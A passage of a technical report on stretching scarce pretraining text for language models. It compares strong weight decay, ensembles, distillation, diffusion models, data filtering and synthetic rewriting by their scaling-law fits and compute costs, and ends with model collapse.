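### Telling the two gains apart

Fits over a narrow range of data sizes can't distinguish a better constant from a better exponent, because a small change in the floor can hide the difference, as it did in the earlier three-point fits. Take the curve L = 1.80 + x^(−0.30), where x is the number of training tokens in billions. A curve with an exponent of 0.33 and a floor of 1.84 stays within 0.012 of it from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. The standard error of the data exponent in Epoch AI's Chinchilla refit was 0.02, so even comparing two fits that precise would barely reveal a difference of 0.03.

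Extrapolation magnifies such errors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and lets their scaling exponents differ. Its extrapolated efficiency gain for 2023 is 3,360-fold, but changing the gap between the exponents by 25% either way gives a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

A convincing test would train models with both methods on samples of the same text over at least four orders of magnitude, such as from 100 million to 1 trillion unique tokens. The researchers would need to retune the settings and model size for each method at every step, since poor tuning at one end changes the fitted slope. They would also have to vary parameters and tokens separately. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points out that fits to compute alone hide how an optimiser's data savings change with model size. The fits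 for both methods should share one loss floor, because the entropy of the test text doesn't depend on the training method.

Researchers can measure the multiplier without a formula by finding how much text the baseline needs to reach the same loss, as Chai and Xiong did for repeated tokens. If the multiplier stays flat across the whole range, the method has improved the constant. If it keeps rising, the exponent is probably larger, and a final run outside the fitted range could check the forecast. Few groups have tried this because it takes so much compute. One run with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about half of Chinchilla's training compute, and a method that repeats its text or trains several models would take many times more.

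## How far can extra compute stand in for new text?

A developer who has run out of new text can still train a larger model, train it for longer, or train several models and combine them. Under ordinary settings the first two soon stop helping, because the model memorises the text. Most of the remedies date from the years when all of deep learning was short of data, and they all require extra compute.

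### Stronger weight decay

In experiments with 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues followed the standard recipe of repeating the text and enlarging the model, using the best number of epochs for each size. Making the model ten times as large lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

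Weight decay, the usual guard against memorisation, shrinks every parameter slightly at each update:

w ← (1 − ηλ) × w − η × (the change that the training text calls for).

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. A parameter stays large only if many updates push it in the same direction. A pattern found in thousands of documents produces many such updates, while the details of a single document produce only one per epoch, and its effect fades before the next. Most developers set λ to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for one with 300 million, and 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. At a learning rate of 0.001, a λ of 3.2 removes 0.32% of each parameter per update, compared with 0.01% when λ is 0.1.

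With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together for each size, larger models did better again:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions of parameters. The largest model had 140 times as many parameters per token as the Chinchilla rule allows. Tuning each size separately mattered. When the researchers gave every model the weight decay that suited the smallest one, loss no longer fell steadily with size.

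The constant 3.43 is the asymptote, the loss that the curve predicts for a model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their asymptotes because they wanted to know how much a model can learn from a fixed text with no limit on compute, and a comparison at a fixed compute budget would favour recipes that need little of it. However, nobody can train a model of unlimited size, and a curve through four model sizes is weak evidence for a limit. The extrapolation adds little here, since the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to match the asymptote and 2.09 times as much to match the real model with 1.4 billion parameters.

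### Ensembles of separately trained models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Suppose model A gives the true token a probability of 0.6 in one place and 0.1 in another, and model B does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.41. Their averaged probability is 0.35 in both places, for a loss of 1.05. The gain comes entirely from disagreement, so two identical models would gain nothing. (Kim and colleagues average the models' raw scores rather than their probabilities, which works in much the same way.)

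Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked out why this helps most when the text repeats. In their simplified model, which measures squared error, an ensemble of K members has

error = shared part + (error of one member − shared part)/K.

The part shared by all members comes from the limited text. The rest depends on chance, such as the random starting values, and in the paper's theory this is the part that grows late in training. Averaging suppresses it, so the members can train for longer. In experiments on 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four reached its lowest loss after about 1.45 times as many epochs as a single model. With 20 members trained on a smaller dataset, the remaining gain shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of members averaged, so two members capture about half of what an unlimited ensemble would gain and four capture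 about three quarters.

Their ensembles of four also had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models with the same total number of parameters. That comparison favors ensembles, since the researchers used no weight decay and large single models need it most. Kim and colleagues ran a fairer test, tuning weight decay throughout. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. An ensemble with an unlimited number of members would reach 3.34, or 3.27 if each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, even though those settings make each member worse on its own.

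The members of an ensemble have to learn separately. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly, as parts of one network, the result beat a single model by only 0.02. Averaging the parameters of separately pretrained models, instead of their predictions, gave close to random scores on benchmarks. One explanation, from a 2023 theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that a text often contains several features that each support the right prediction. A single model tends to learn one of them, and models with different starting points learn different ones.

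The table lists the results for 200 million tokens. The multiplier for the ensemble of small models is calculated from the published data laws, and the other multipliers come from Kim and colleagues.

| Recipe | Loss | Multiplier at the estimated limit | Multiplier for the best trained model or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best size and epochs | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
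| Unlimited members of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | about 3.6 | |
| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

### Does the fivefold gain survive at larger scale?

Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a data law to each of the three main recipes. The exponents all lay between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If the true exponents and floors are the same for all three recipes, the multiplier stays at about five regardless of the amount of text.

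That conclusion rests on three fitted constants and four points per recipe, over an eightfold range of data. For the best recipe, each point is an extrapolation to unlimited ensemble members and then to unlimited model size. An error of 0.02 in the loss of 3.17 would matter little, moving the multiplier to 4.7 or 5.4. An error in the exponent would matter more. If the best recipe's exponent were 0.01 below the standard recipe's, the multiplier would fall to about 3 by 30 trillion tokens, and if it were 0.01 above, the multiplier would rise to between 8 and 9.

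The exponent also depends on the formula. Xu and colleagues proposed a law they call SoftQ, in which a shortage of text costs a large model more than a small one:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the limit on loss shifts from model size to data. When fitted to Kim and colleagues' strongly regularised runs, SoftQ had a typical error of 0.008, compared with 0.040 for the Chinchilla formula. When fitted to Xu and colleagues' own runs, it predicts a loss of 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125) for a model of unlimited size, with U in billions. That exponent is about half of Kim and colleagues' figure, and the floor of 0.306 is far lower than theirs. The two recipes could still share the same true exponent, but four points are too few to establish that.

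The gains carry over to benchmarks. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and ran three question-answering tests only at the end. Their best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each averaged 64.4% across the tests, compared with 60.7% for one strongly regularised model of that size.

They also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. Some of the gain came from better tuning, not ensembling. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, while the model trained on 73 billion kept the original settings.

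### Compressing an ensemble into one model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text without a prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on nine batches of generated text for every batch of the original text. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the student 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without distillation. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain and takes an eighth of the compute to run. By the fitted data law, the standard recipe would need about 2.8 times as much text to match the student's loss.

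A model can also be used to train a better model of the same size. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44 when half of the student's training text was original and the teacher generated the rest. When the teacher generated all of it, the student's loss was 4.07. The improvement required no original text beyond the 200 million tokens used to train the teacher. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the student is an implicit ensemble of two models, because it starts from new random values and can learn features that the teacher missed while also imitating what the teacher learned.

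### Slowrun and snapshots from a single run

NanoGPT Slowrun is an open challenge to reach the lowest loss on web text with 100 million training tokens and no limit on compute. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched a standard baseline trained on 1 billion tokens.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) details a nearly identical result with eight such models, each trained for 32 epochs. Together the models processed 25.6 billion tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. One model of the same size trained for one epoch on 1 billion tokens would need 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the ensemble used about 26 times as much compute to save nine tenths of the text.

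This tenfold multiplier is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' fivefold one, because the Slowrun baseline is weaker. On the same reference curve, one of the 1.8-billion-parameter models already matches 2.3 times its text after a single pass and 4.0 times after four passes, so only the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from further repetition and ensembling. One model trained for four epochs had a loss of 3.365, while four models trained for one epoch each had a combined loss of 3.687, so it is better to repeat the text first and add models to the ensemble later.

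Mandal and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed for an ensemble by building it from snapshots of one training run. In each cycle, the learning rate starts high, which moves the model to a new region of parameter space, then falls over two epochs as the model settles there. They save a snapshot, raise the learning rate and start again. After the first eight cycles, they also train each new snapshot to imitate the previous one's probabilities, which they call chain distillation. They then use a small held-out sample to set each snapshot's weight in the average. This weighting often favours snapshots that are mediocre alone but make different mistakes. Of the top eight snapshots by this method, only two were among the eight with the lowest individual losses.

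Two such 128-epoch runs produced 128 snapshots and a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for the eight separate models. This raises the multiplier from 10 to 12. Without chain distillation, the loss was 3.028. Five runs totalling 960 epochs reached a loss of 2.987, a multiplier of 12.9.

The snapshots matched the eight separate models after about 56 epochs in total instead of 256, which Mandal and colleagues describe as a 4.6-fold saving. Compute falls by a smaller factor, somewhat less than three, because the snapshot runs also have to run a teacher and they pass text five times through ten of the network's thirty layers throughout training. The separate models do this only in the second half of training.

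Snapshots from a single run also disagree less than models trained separately. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained models that shared an early part of their training and then separated. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, following a power law. This fits Mandal and colleagues' finding that a single run is best up to about 128 epochs, after which it is better to start a second run from new random values.

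### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model learns to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. For each training passage, the software randomly chooses a masking rate between 0 and 100% and which tokens to hide, then trains the model to recover them from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with only gaps and fills them in over several steps. Because the gaps differ each time, a repeated passage gives the model a different prediction task in every epoch.

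Two 2025 papers, one by Prabhudesai and colleagues and one by Ni and colleagues, reported that diffusion models beat standard ones when text is scarce and training repeats it many times. Their explanations included the freedom to predict in any order and the extra variety from random masking. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result, then gave both kinds of model the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues had recommended. The table shows losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

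| Weight decay | Standard model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, standard models went from trailing diffusion models by 0.28 in loss to leading by 0.06. The two kinds of model were also close at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The lead doesn't prove that standard models are better, because a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss. But the diffusion models' original advantage seems to have come largely from their built-in regularisation, since the standard models they were compared with had too little.

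Xu and colleagues then borrowed the masking for standard models. Their method, masked-input regularisation, adds a second loss for predicting the next token after some of the earlier tokens have vanished:

total loss = loss on the original text + λ × loss on the masked text,

where λ now sets the weight of the second part. A model can't rely on an exact memorised opening if parts of it keep disappearing. On top of strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss by 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, and it helped with computer code as well. They estimate that it is worth about 1.3 times as much text. Each step processes the text twice, so it roughly doubles the training compute.

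The benchmark evidence for masking is weak. The largest gain, 10 percentage points, was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model without masking scored 45% there, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the improvement may mostly reflect a change in how often the model answers yes.

### What a saved token costs

The table compares the compute each method used with the compute needed to reach the same loss by training on more text. In the first three rows, the model trained on more text is Kim and colleagues' best standard model, which has 600 million parameters and is trained for four epochs. In the last three, it is a single model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained for one epoch.

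| Method | Multiplier | Training compute (FLOPs) | Compute with more text (FLOPs) | Ratio | Extra FLOPs per token saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Five such models, 16 epochs each | 3.75 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 12 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Student of 300 million parameters, distilled from eight | about 2.8 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 20 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
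| Eight models of 1.8 billion parameters, 32 epochs each | 10 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Snapshots, 256 epochs in total | 12 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Snapshots, 960 epochs in total | 12.9 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 75 | 8.6 × 10¹¹ |

Strong weight decay uses by far the least compute per token of text saved. Ensembles save more text but use roughly seven times as much compute per token. At a sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, the eight separate models would save about 12 million tokens an hour. The final increase, from 256 to 960 epochs of snapshots, saves another 91 million tokens at about 8 × 10¹² FLOPs each, some 35 times the average up to that point.

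These figures are too low for the last three rows, because they leave out the repeated layers and the teacher's predictions. They also leave out tuning. Kim and colleagues accepted a combination of settings for a single model only if all six neighbouring combinations did worse, so each accepted result took at least seven runs. They also mention many smaller exploratory runs.

The compute needed to run an ensemble follows the same 2N rule as for any model, summed over the members. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each take 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token in total, 12 times as many as the standard model they outperform. The distilled student takes half as many as the standard model, which makes distillation attractive for any widely used system despite the compute it takes in training. With all 128 snapshots, the running compute would exceed the training compute after 600 million tokens of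 output. Mandal and colleagues found that 16 snapshots do almost as well, but they still require 16 passes through a network for each token.

### A five-term law and its extrapolation

An October 2026 paper by Baron and colleagues combines these effects in a single formula. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers summarise it. With R as the number of epochs after the first and M as the number of ensemble members, the law is

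L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν × U^ε × (1 + R)^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ.

The first three terms are Chinchilla's, and the fourth is the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The new fifth term is the gain from ensembling, which is zero for a single model and approaches a ceiling as the ensemble grows. If μ were 1, in line with the 1/K pattern in the experiments above, an ensemble of eight models would reach 87.5% of that ceiling.

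Baron and colleagues also fitted power laws for how weight decay and learning rate should change with model size, text and epochs. At 16 times the compute used for fitting, settings chosen with these laws came within 0.01 of the best loss in every direction they tested, while each earlier rule of thumb failed in at least one. This helps anyone planning such a run, but it doesn't test the five-term law's forecasts of loss.

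For 5 trillion unique tokens, the Chinchilla rule recommends 250 billion parameters. In the forecast that has attracted attention, the new law recommends about 7,000 times as many, or 1.75 quadrillion, for the same text and 10²⁹ FLOPs. That figure is the total across all members of the ensemble. By the 6ND rule, 10²⁹ FLOPs is enough for fewer than two passes over the text if all those parameters are trained separately, yet the plan has each model train for several epochs. Much of the total must therefore consist of snapshots that share a training run, and the individual networks would be considerably smaller than that figure suggests.

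One of the datasets used to fit the settings had 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. Even Kim and colleagues' largest experiments used only 1.6 billion tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than 5 trillion. The compute is also about 200 times that of Grok 4. In an extrapolation this large, small errors in the law's many exponents could change the recommended model size by orders of magnitude. The recommendation to use a very large model is better supported than the specific size, since Kim and colleagues also found that very large models improve results on a fixed amount of text if weight decay increases with model size.

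It is uncertain whether ensembles would help as much at that size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared pairs of similar open-weight models and found that the gain from averaging shrinks with model size as N^(−0.12) to N^(−0.20). At those rates, a model a thousand times larger would keep 25% to 44% of the gain. But the rest of the reducible loss shrinks faster, so averaging would account for a growing share of the remaining possible improvement.

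Suppose, optimistically, that the Slowrun result held at the frontier, so that 26 times the compute could make up for having a tenth of the text. Matching a compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens (2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs) with 30 trillion tokens would then take about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would have enough for this about two years after they had enough for the ordinary run.

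## How far can filtered or machine-written text stretch the supply?

Ensembles and heavy repetition save text but require a lot of compute. Developers more often stretch the supply by changing the text itself. They filter the web for pages that teach a model more per token, and they use existing models to write additional text. However, filtering leaves fewer tokens, and it is hard to establish how much machine-written text contains that the original text did not.

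### How filters work

Most filtering pipelines start with deduplication. Exact deduplication removes identical copies of a page. Fuzzy deduplication also removes near-copies, which it finds by checking how many short runs of words two pages share. Simple rules then discard low-quality pages, such as those that contain hardly any common English words or repeat the same lines.

A quality classifier scores what remains. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) describes the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a popular filtered dataset. A large model rated 450,000 pages for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those ratings, then scored 15 trillion tokens of web text. Training on 38 billion tokens of the selected text gave the same performance as training on 300 billion unselected tokens, nearly eight times as many.

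Researchers can also choose documents by their measured effect on a model. They train small models on different samples, or estimate how an update on one document would change the loss on some target text. They then keep the documents that help most. This takes more compute per document, but it relies less on anyone's idea of what good text looks like.

All these methods discard a lot of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied five standard filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build most open datasets.

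| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little internal repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English, according to a classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

### Ten passes over the best tenth

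Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens and a filter that keeps the best tenth. With a training budget of 1 trillion tokens, it can train once on all the text or ten times on the filtered text. The table estimates the value of repeated tokens using the 2023 law of Muennighoff and colleagues, which caps the value of a repeated dataset at 16.4 times its size. The last column shows how many unfiltered tokens one filtered token must be worth for filtering to be the better choice.

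| Tokens processed | Passes over everything | Passes over the filtered text | Effective tokens, everything | Effective tokens, filtered | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 10 | 1 trillion | 782 billion | 1.3 |
| 10 trillion | 10 | 100 | 7.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | | | 16.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 10 |

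A filter with FineWeb-Edu's eightfold advantage would help in the first three rows and hurt in the last. The advantage needed rises with compute until it equals one divided by the share of text kept. Chai and Xiong's measurements are less favourable to repetition. At about 230 training tokens per parameter, they imply that repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones after ten epochs. The filtered text in the second row would then be worth 550 billion tokens, and the advantage needed would be 1.8. That advantage would be higher with fewer tokens per parameter.

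Experiments confirm that a strict filter can make a model worse by leaving so little text that it has to be repeated. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), loosening the filter beat repeating the best slice when that slice held only 26 million tokens, but the advantage faded when the slice was five or ten times as large. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that new, unfiltered text beat repeated, strictly filtered text, and suggests that a moderate filter would beat both. It also found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated text.

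By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, in German, training repeatedly on carefully selected pages beat training on a more varied random sample. A model with 350 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of the selected text even outperformed one with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion random tokens. But one of the filtered sets needed only about three passes, and the repetition studies found that so few passes do almost no harm.

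### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues tested training without a filter. They trained models of several sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, varied the number of passes over the data, and compared the lowest losses the models could reach. They measured loss on three collections of cleaner text, which should have favoured the filtered versions.

For a model with 15 million parameters, raw text showed no sign of catching up with the four looser filters. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually did better than all five, and it overtook them sooner in larger models. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which might seem to make the comparison unfair, but raw text still did better when the researchers tried that filter with 100 million tokens.

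They then deliberately added junk text. Random strings of letters did little harm to the larger models. Extra web pages with their words in random order even lowered the loss of the 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much scrambled text as real text. A scrambled page still shows which words tend to occur together. Their explanation is that a large model has room to handle bad text separately, whereas in a small model it competes with the good text. False statements should do more damage, but they seem fairly rare. For questions in four subjects of the MMLU exam, matching pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

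The compute needed for raw text to overtake filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that raw text would overtake filtered text on a Common Crawl dataset of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

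They reached that figure under each of two assumptions, a fixed ratio of 600 tokens per parameter and a fixed four epochs. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the assumptions describe very different runs. By the 6ND rule, 600 tokens per parameter means a model with 17 trillion parameters and about 42 passes over the text, while four epochs means a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in the pool. The researchers still expect filtering to be important at present budgets, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat the discarded text as worthless when estimating the long-run supply.

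### Does better text change the exponent?

Bansal and colleagues found that filtering barely changed the data exponent in machine translation. But Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* that both the constants and the exponents change. They built 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 with different filters and 9 with machine-rewritten text, and trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters.

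Changes to the constant and the exponent often work against each other. With a light filter, the data term was 1,537/D^0.23. Also removing offensive pages, badly formatted text and exact duplicates changed it to 157/D^0.16, which has a better constant but a worse exponent. At 1 trillion tokens, the data term is 2.7 with the light filter and about 2 with the heavier one. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on these constants, and at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B it differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

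Some of that variation is probably noise. Across the filtered datasets, the constant and the exponent of the data term rose and fell together almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.96). The same pattern would appear if the fits could barely separate the effects of the two, as it did in Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla data when a few excluded runs were restored. One of the fitted loss floors is only 0.05, which is implausibly low for English text.

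The savings from deduplication call for the same caution. On the fitted curves, exact deduplication removes 17% of the text and cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss 100-fold. Fuzzy deduplication at a similarity threshold of 0.7 cuts it another tenfold. These figures multiply to 1,000-fold, but Ardalani and colleagues put the combined saving at 300-fold. More usefully, they find that the ranking of datasets changes with scale, so the filter that works best in small experiments may be the wrong choice for a large run.

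### Rephrased pages and text from scratch

Developers produce synthetic text for pretraining in two main ways. In generation from scratch, a developer gives a large model a topic and asks for a text such as a textbook chapter or a story. Mixtral-8x7B generated Cosmopedia, an open dataset of about 27 billion tokens, this way. The knowledge in the text comes from the model, along with the model's gaps and errors. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing web page as an encyclopedia article, a table or a list of questions and answers, so most of the facts come from the page. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models are synthetic, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text.

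*BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. The company's 8-billion-parameter models averaged 56.6% on 14 benchmarks after training on 180 billion tokens of ordinary web text, 58.6% when the mixture included Cosmopedia, and 63.7% when it included the company's own rephrased text. The model trained on the last mixture passed the web-only score after 23.2 billion tokens, which the company calls a 7.7-fold speedup. That comparison leaves out the compute spent on rephrasing. It also makes rephrasing look more effective than it is, because the company rewrote a carefully selected set of pages, while the web-only model trained on lightly filtered text.

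Smaller tests in the same paper are more informative because they control the source. Each used a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion web tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different web tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion web tokens and machine-written continuations | 46.2% |
| 10 billion web tokens and summaries of them | 46.7% |
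| 10 billion web tokens and Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| 10 billion web tokens, rephrased by a 1-billion-parameter model | 47.3% |
| The same, rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter model | 48.8% |
| The same, rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model | 49.2% |

Doubling the unique text raised benchmark scores by 0.7 points, while rephrasing the text already in use raised them by up to 3.7. But benchmarks consist largely of questions, and rephrasing can make training text more like those questions. A lower loss on ordinary web text would be better evidence that rephrasing replaces missing data.

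Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how far machine-written text can stretch a fixed supply. They returned to their earlier setting of 200 million web tokens and unlimited training compute, and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times. With carefully tuned mixing, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model on the original kind of web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a data-efficiency multiplier of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the multiplier to 1.64, and inserting machine-written explanations between the parts of each page raised it to 1.80. These gains added to those from ensembling.

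The 32 rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as 96 million new tokens would have, so each rewritten token was worth less than 3% of a new one. Producing the rewrites takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 1.7 × 10¹² for each new token they replace. That is about eight times the figure for the best ensemble in the group's 2025 study. A smaller rewriting model would use less compute, and a developer can reuse the rewrites for later models.

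### A scaling law for rewritten text

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, asked how much of a training set should consist of rewrites once someone has to pay for them. With w as the rewritten share of the D training tokens and U as the number of unique natural tokens, their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(w) + P × (1 − w)^s × max(0, (1 − w)D/U − 1).

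The last term penalises every pass over the natural text after the first, following Lovelace and colleagues. The floor E(w) depends on the mixture. It falls if rewrites cover something that the web text lacks, and rises when they crowd out too much natural text. The law assumes that rewrites change this floor and leave the exponents alone. Total compute is

C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × w × D,

where N_r is the size of the rewriter, which uses 2N_r operations per token to process the source and another 2N_r to write the new version. Rewriting is expensive relative to training a small model and cheap relative to training a large one.

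One set of experiments used plentiful natural text and rewrites from SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to a predicted 32% at 10²² FLOPs. At the larger budget, the researchers trained four 22-billion-parameter models with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The 32% model did best, with a loss within 1.1% of the forecast, and by the formula above the rewriting took less than 2% of the compute. Qin and colleagues, whose law counts each paraphrase as a fraction of a new token, had projected that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. This result counts against that projection, although the 22-billion-parameter models were not short of natural text.

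The model with 32% rewrites averaged 0.983 bits per byte across 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 without them. It beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 with about a tenth of the training compute. A third of the average gain came from computer code, while results on ordinary web pages and Wikipedia barely changed.

The other experiments more closely match the situation of a leading developer that has run out of text and has no stronger model to copy. Roberts and colleagues fixed the natural text at 5 billion tokens. For each model size, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same text, then taught it to rewrite using 7 million tokens of examples from a much stronger model. The table gives the results for 3 billion parameters, with enough compute for 24 passes over the natural text.

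| Share of rewrites | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 0%, end of training | 1.512 |
| 0%, best point during training | 1.241 |
| 47% (the law's choice) | 1.178 |
| 71% | about 1.165 |
| 100%, best point during training | 1.264 |

The run with 71% rewrites made fewer than five passes over the natural text and added 58 billion rewritten tokens, so it used most of the extra compute on new versions instead of heavy repetition. It ended about 6% below the best that the natural text achieved in that run. That baseline may be weak because the researchers did not retune regularisation for heavy repetition, and retuning made a large difference in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Rewrites also helped less when the natural text came from DCLM, another filtered web dataset.

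### New information, better format or borrowed knowledge

Some of the gain from rewriting comes from knowledge that the rewriter learned elsewhere. In the experiments with SmolLM2, the best share of rewritten text for mathematics and code reached 100%. SmolLM2 had been trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, while the natural text contained little of either. Counting only the web pages in such an experiment omits the text used to train the rewriter. The same applies to counting only the 200 million tokens in the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, since Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion.

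Format accounts for another part of the benefit. *BeyondWeb* compared rewriters from four model families and found no sign that more capable models produced better training text. OLMo-2-7B, the weakest of the four on benchmarks, produced the best. Simple summaries did almost as well as Cosmopedia, which suggests that packing more facts into each token explains much of the benefit of text generated from scratch.

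The best evidence that rewriting can help without much outside knowledge comes from rewriters trained on the same 5 billion tokens as their target models. The outside examples they used amounted to 0.14% of the natural text. A model trained only on a dataset cannot add facts that the dataset lacks, but it can use extra compute to restate the dataset's contents in forms that are easier for another model to learn from. The distilled students in Kim and colleagues' earlier work improved in a similar way.

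Rewrites should not count as unique data. They make the existing unique data, U, more useful, and if an outside model wrote them, the count should also include that model's training text. At most 9 trillion of Trinity's 17 trillion tokens are natural text, and a comparison with an older dataset of natural text should use the smaller number.

### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors can build up when each new model trains on text from the previous one, an effect they called model collapse. As *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises the result, the models first drift from the true distribution of the data and later lose rare events permanently. Sampling alone can cause this loss. Suppose a fact appears once per million tokens on average, and each generation trains only on a million tokens written by the last. A sample has about a 37% chance of missing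 the fact, and once it is missing, no later generation can learn it.

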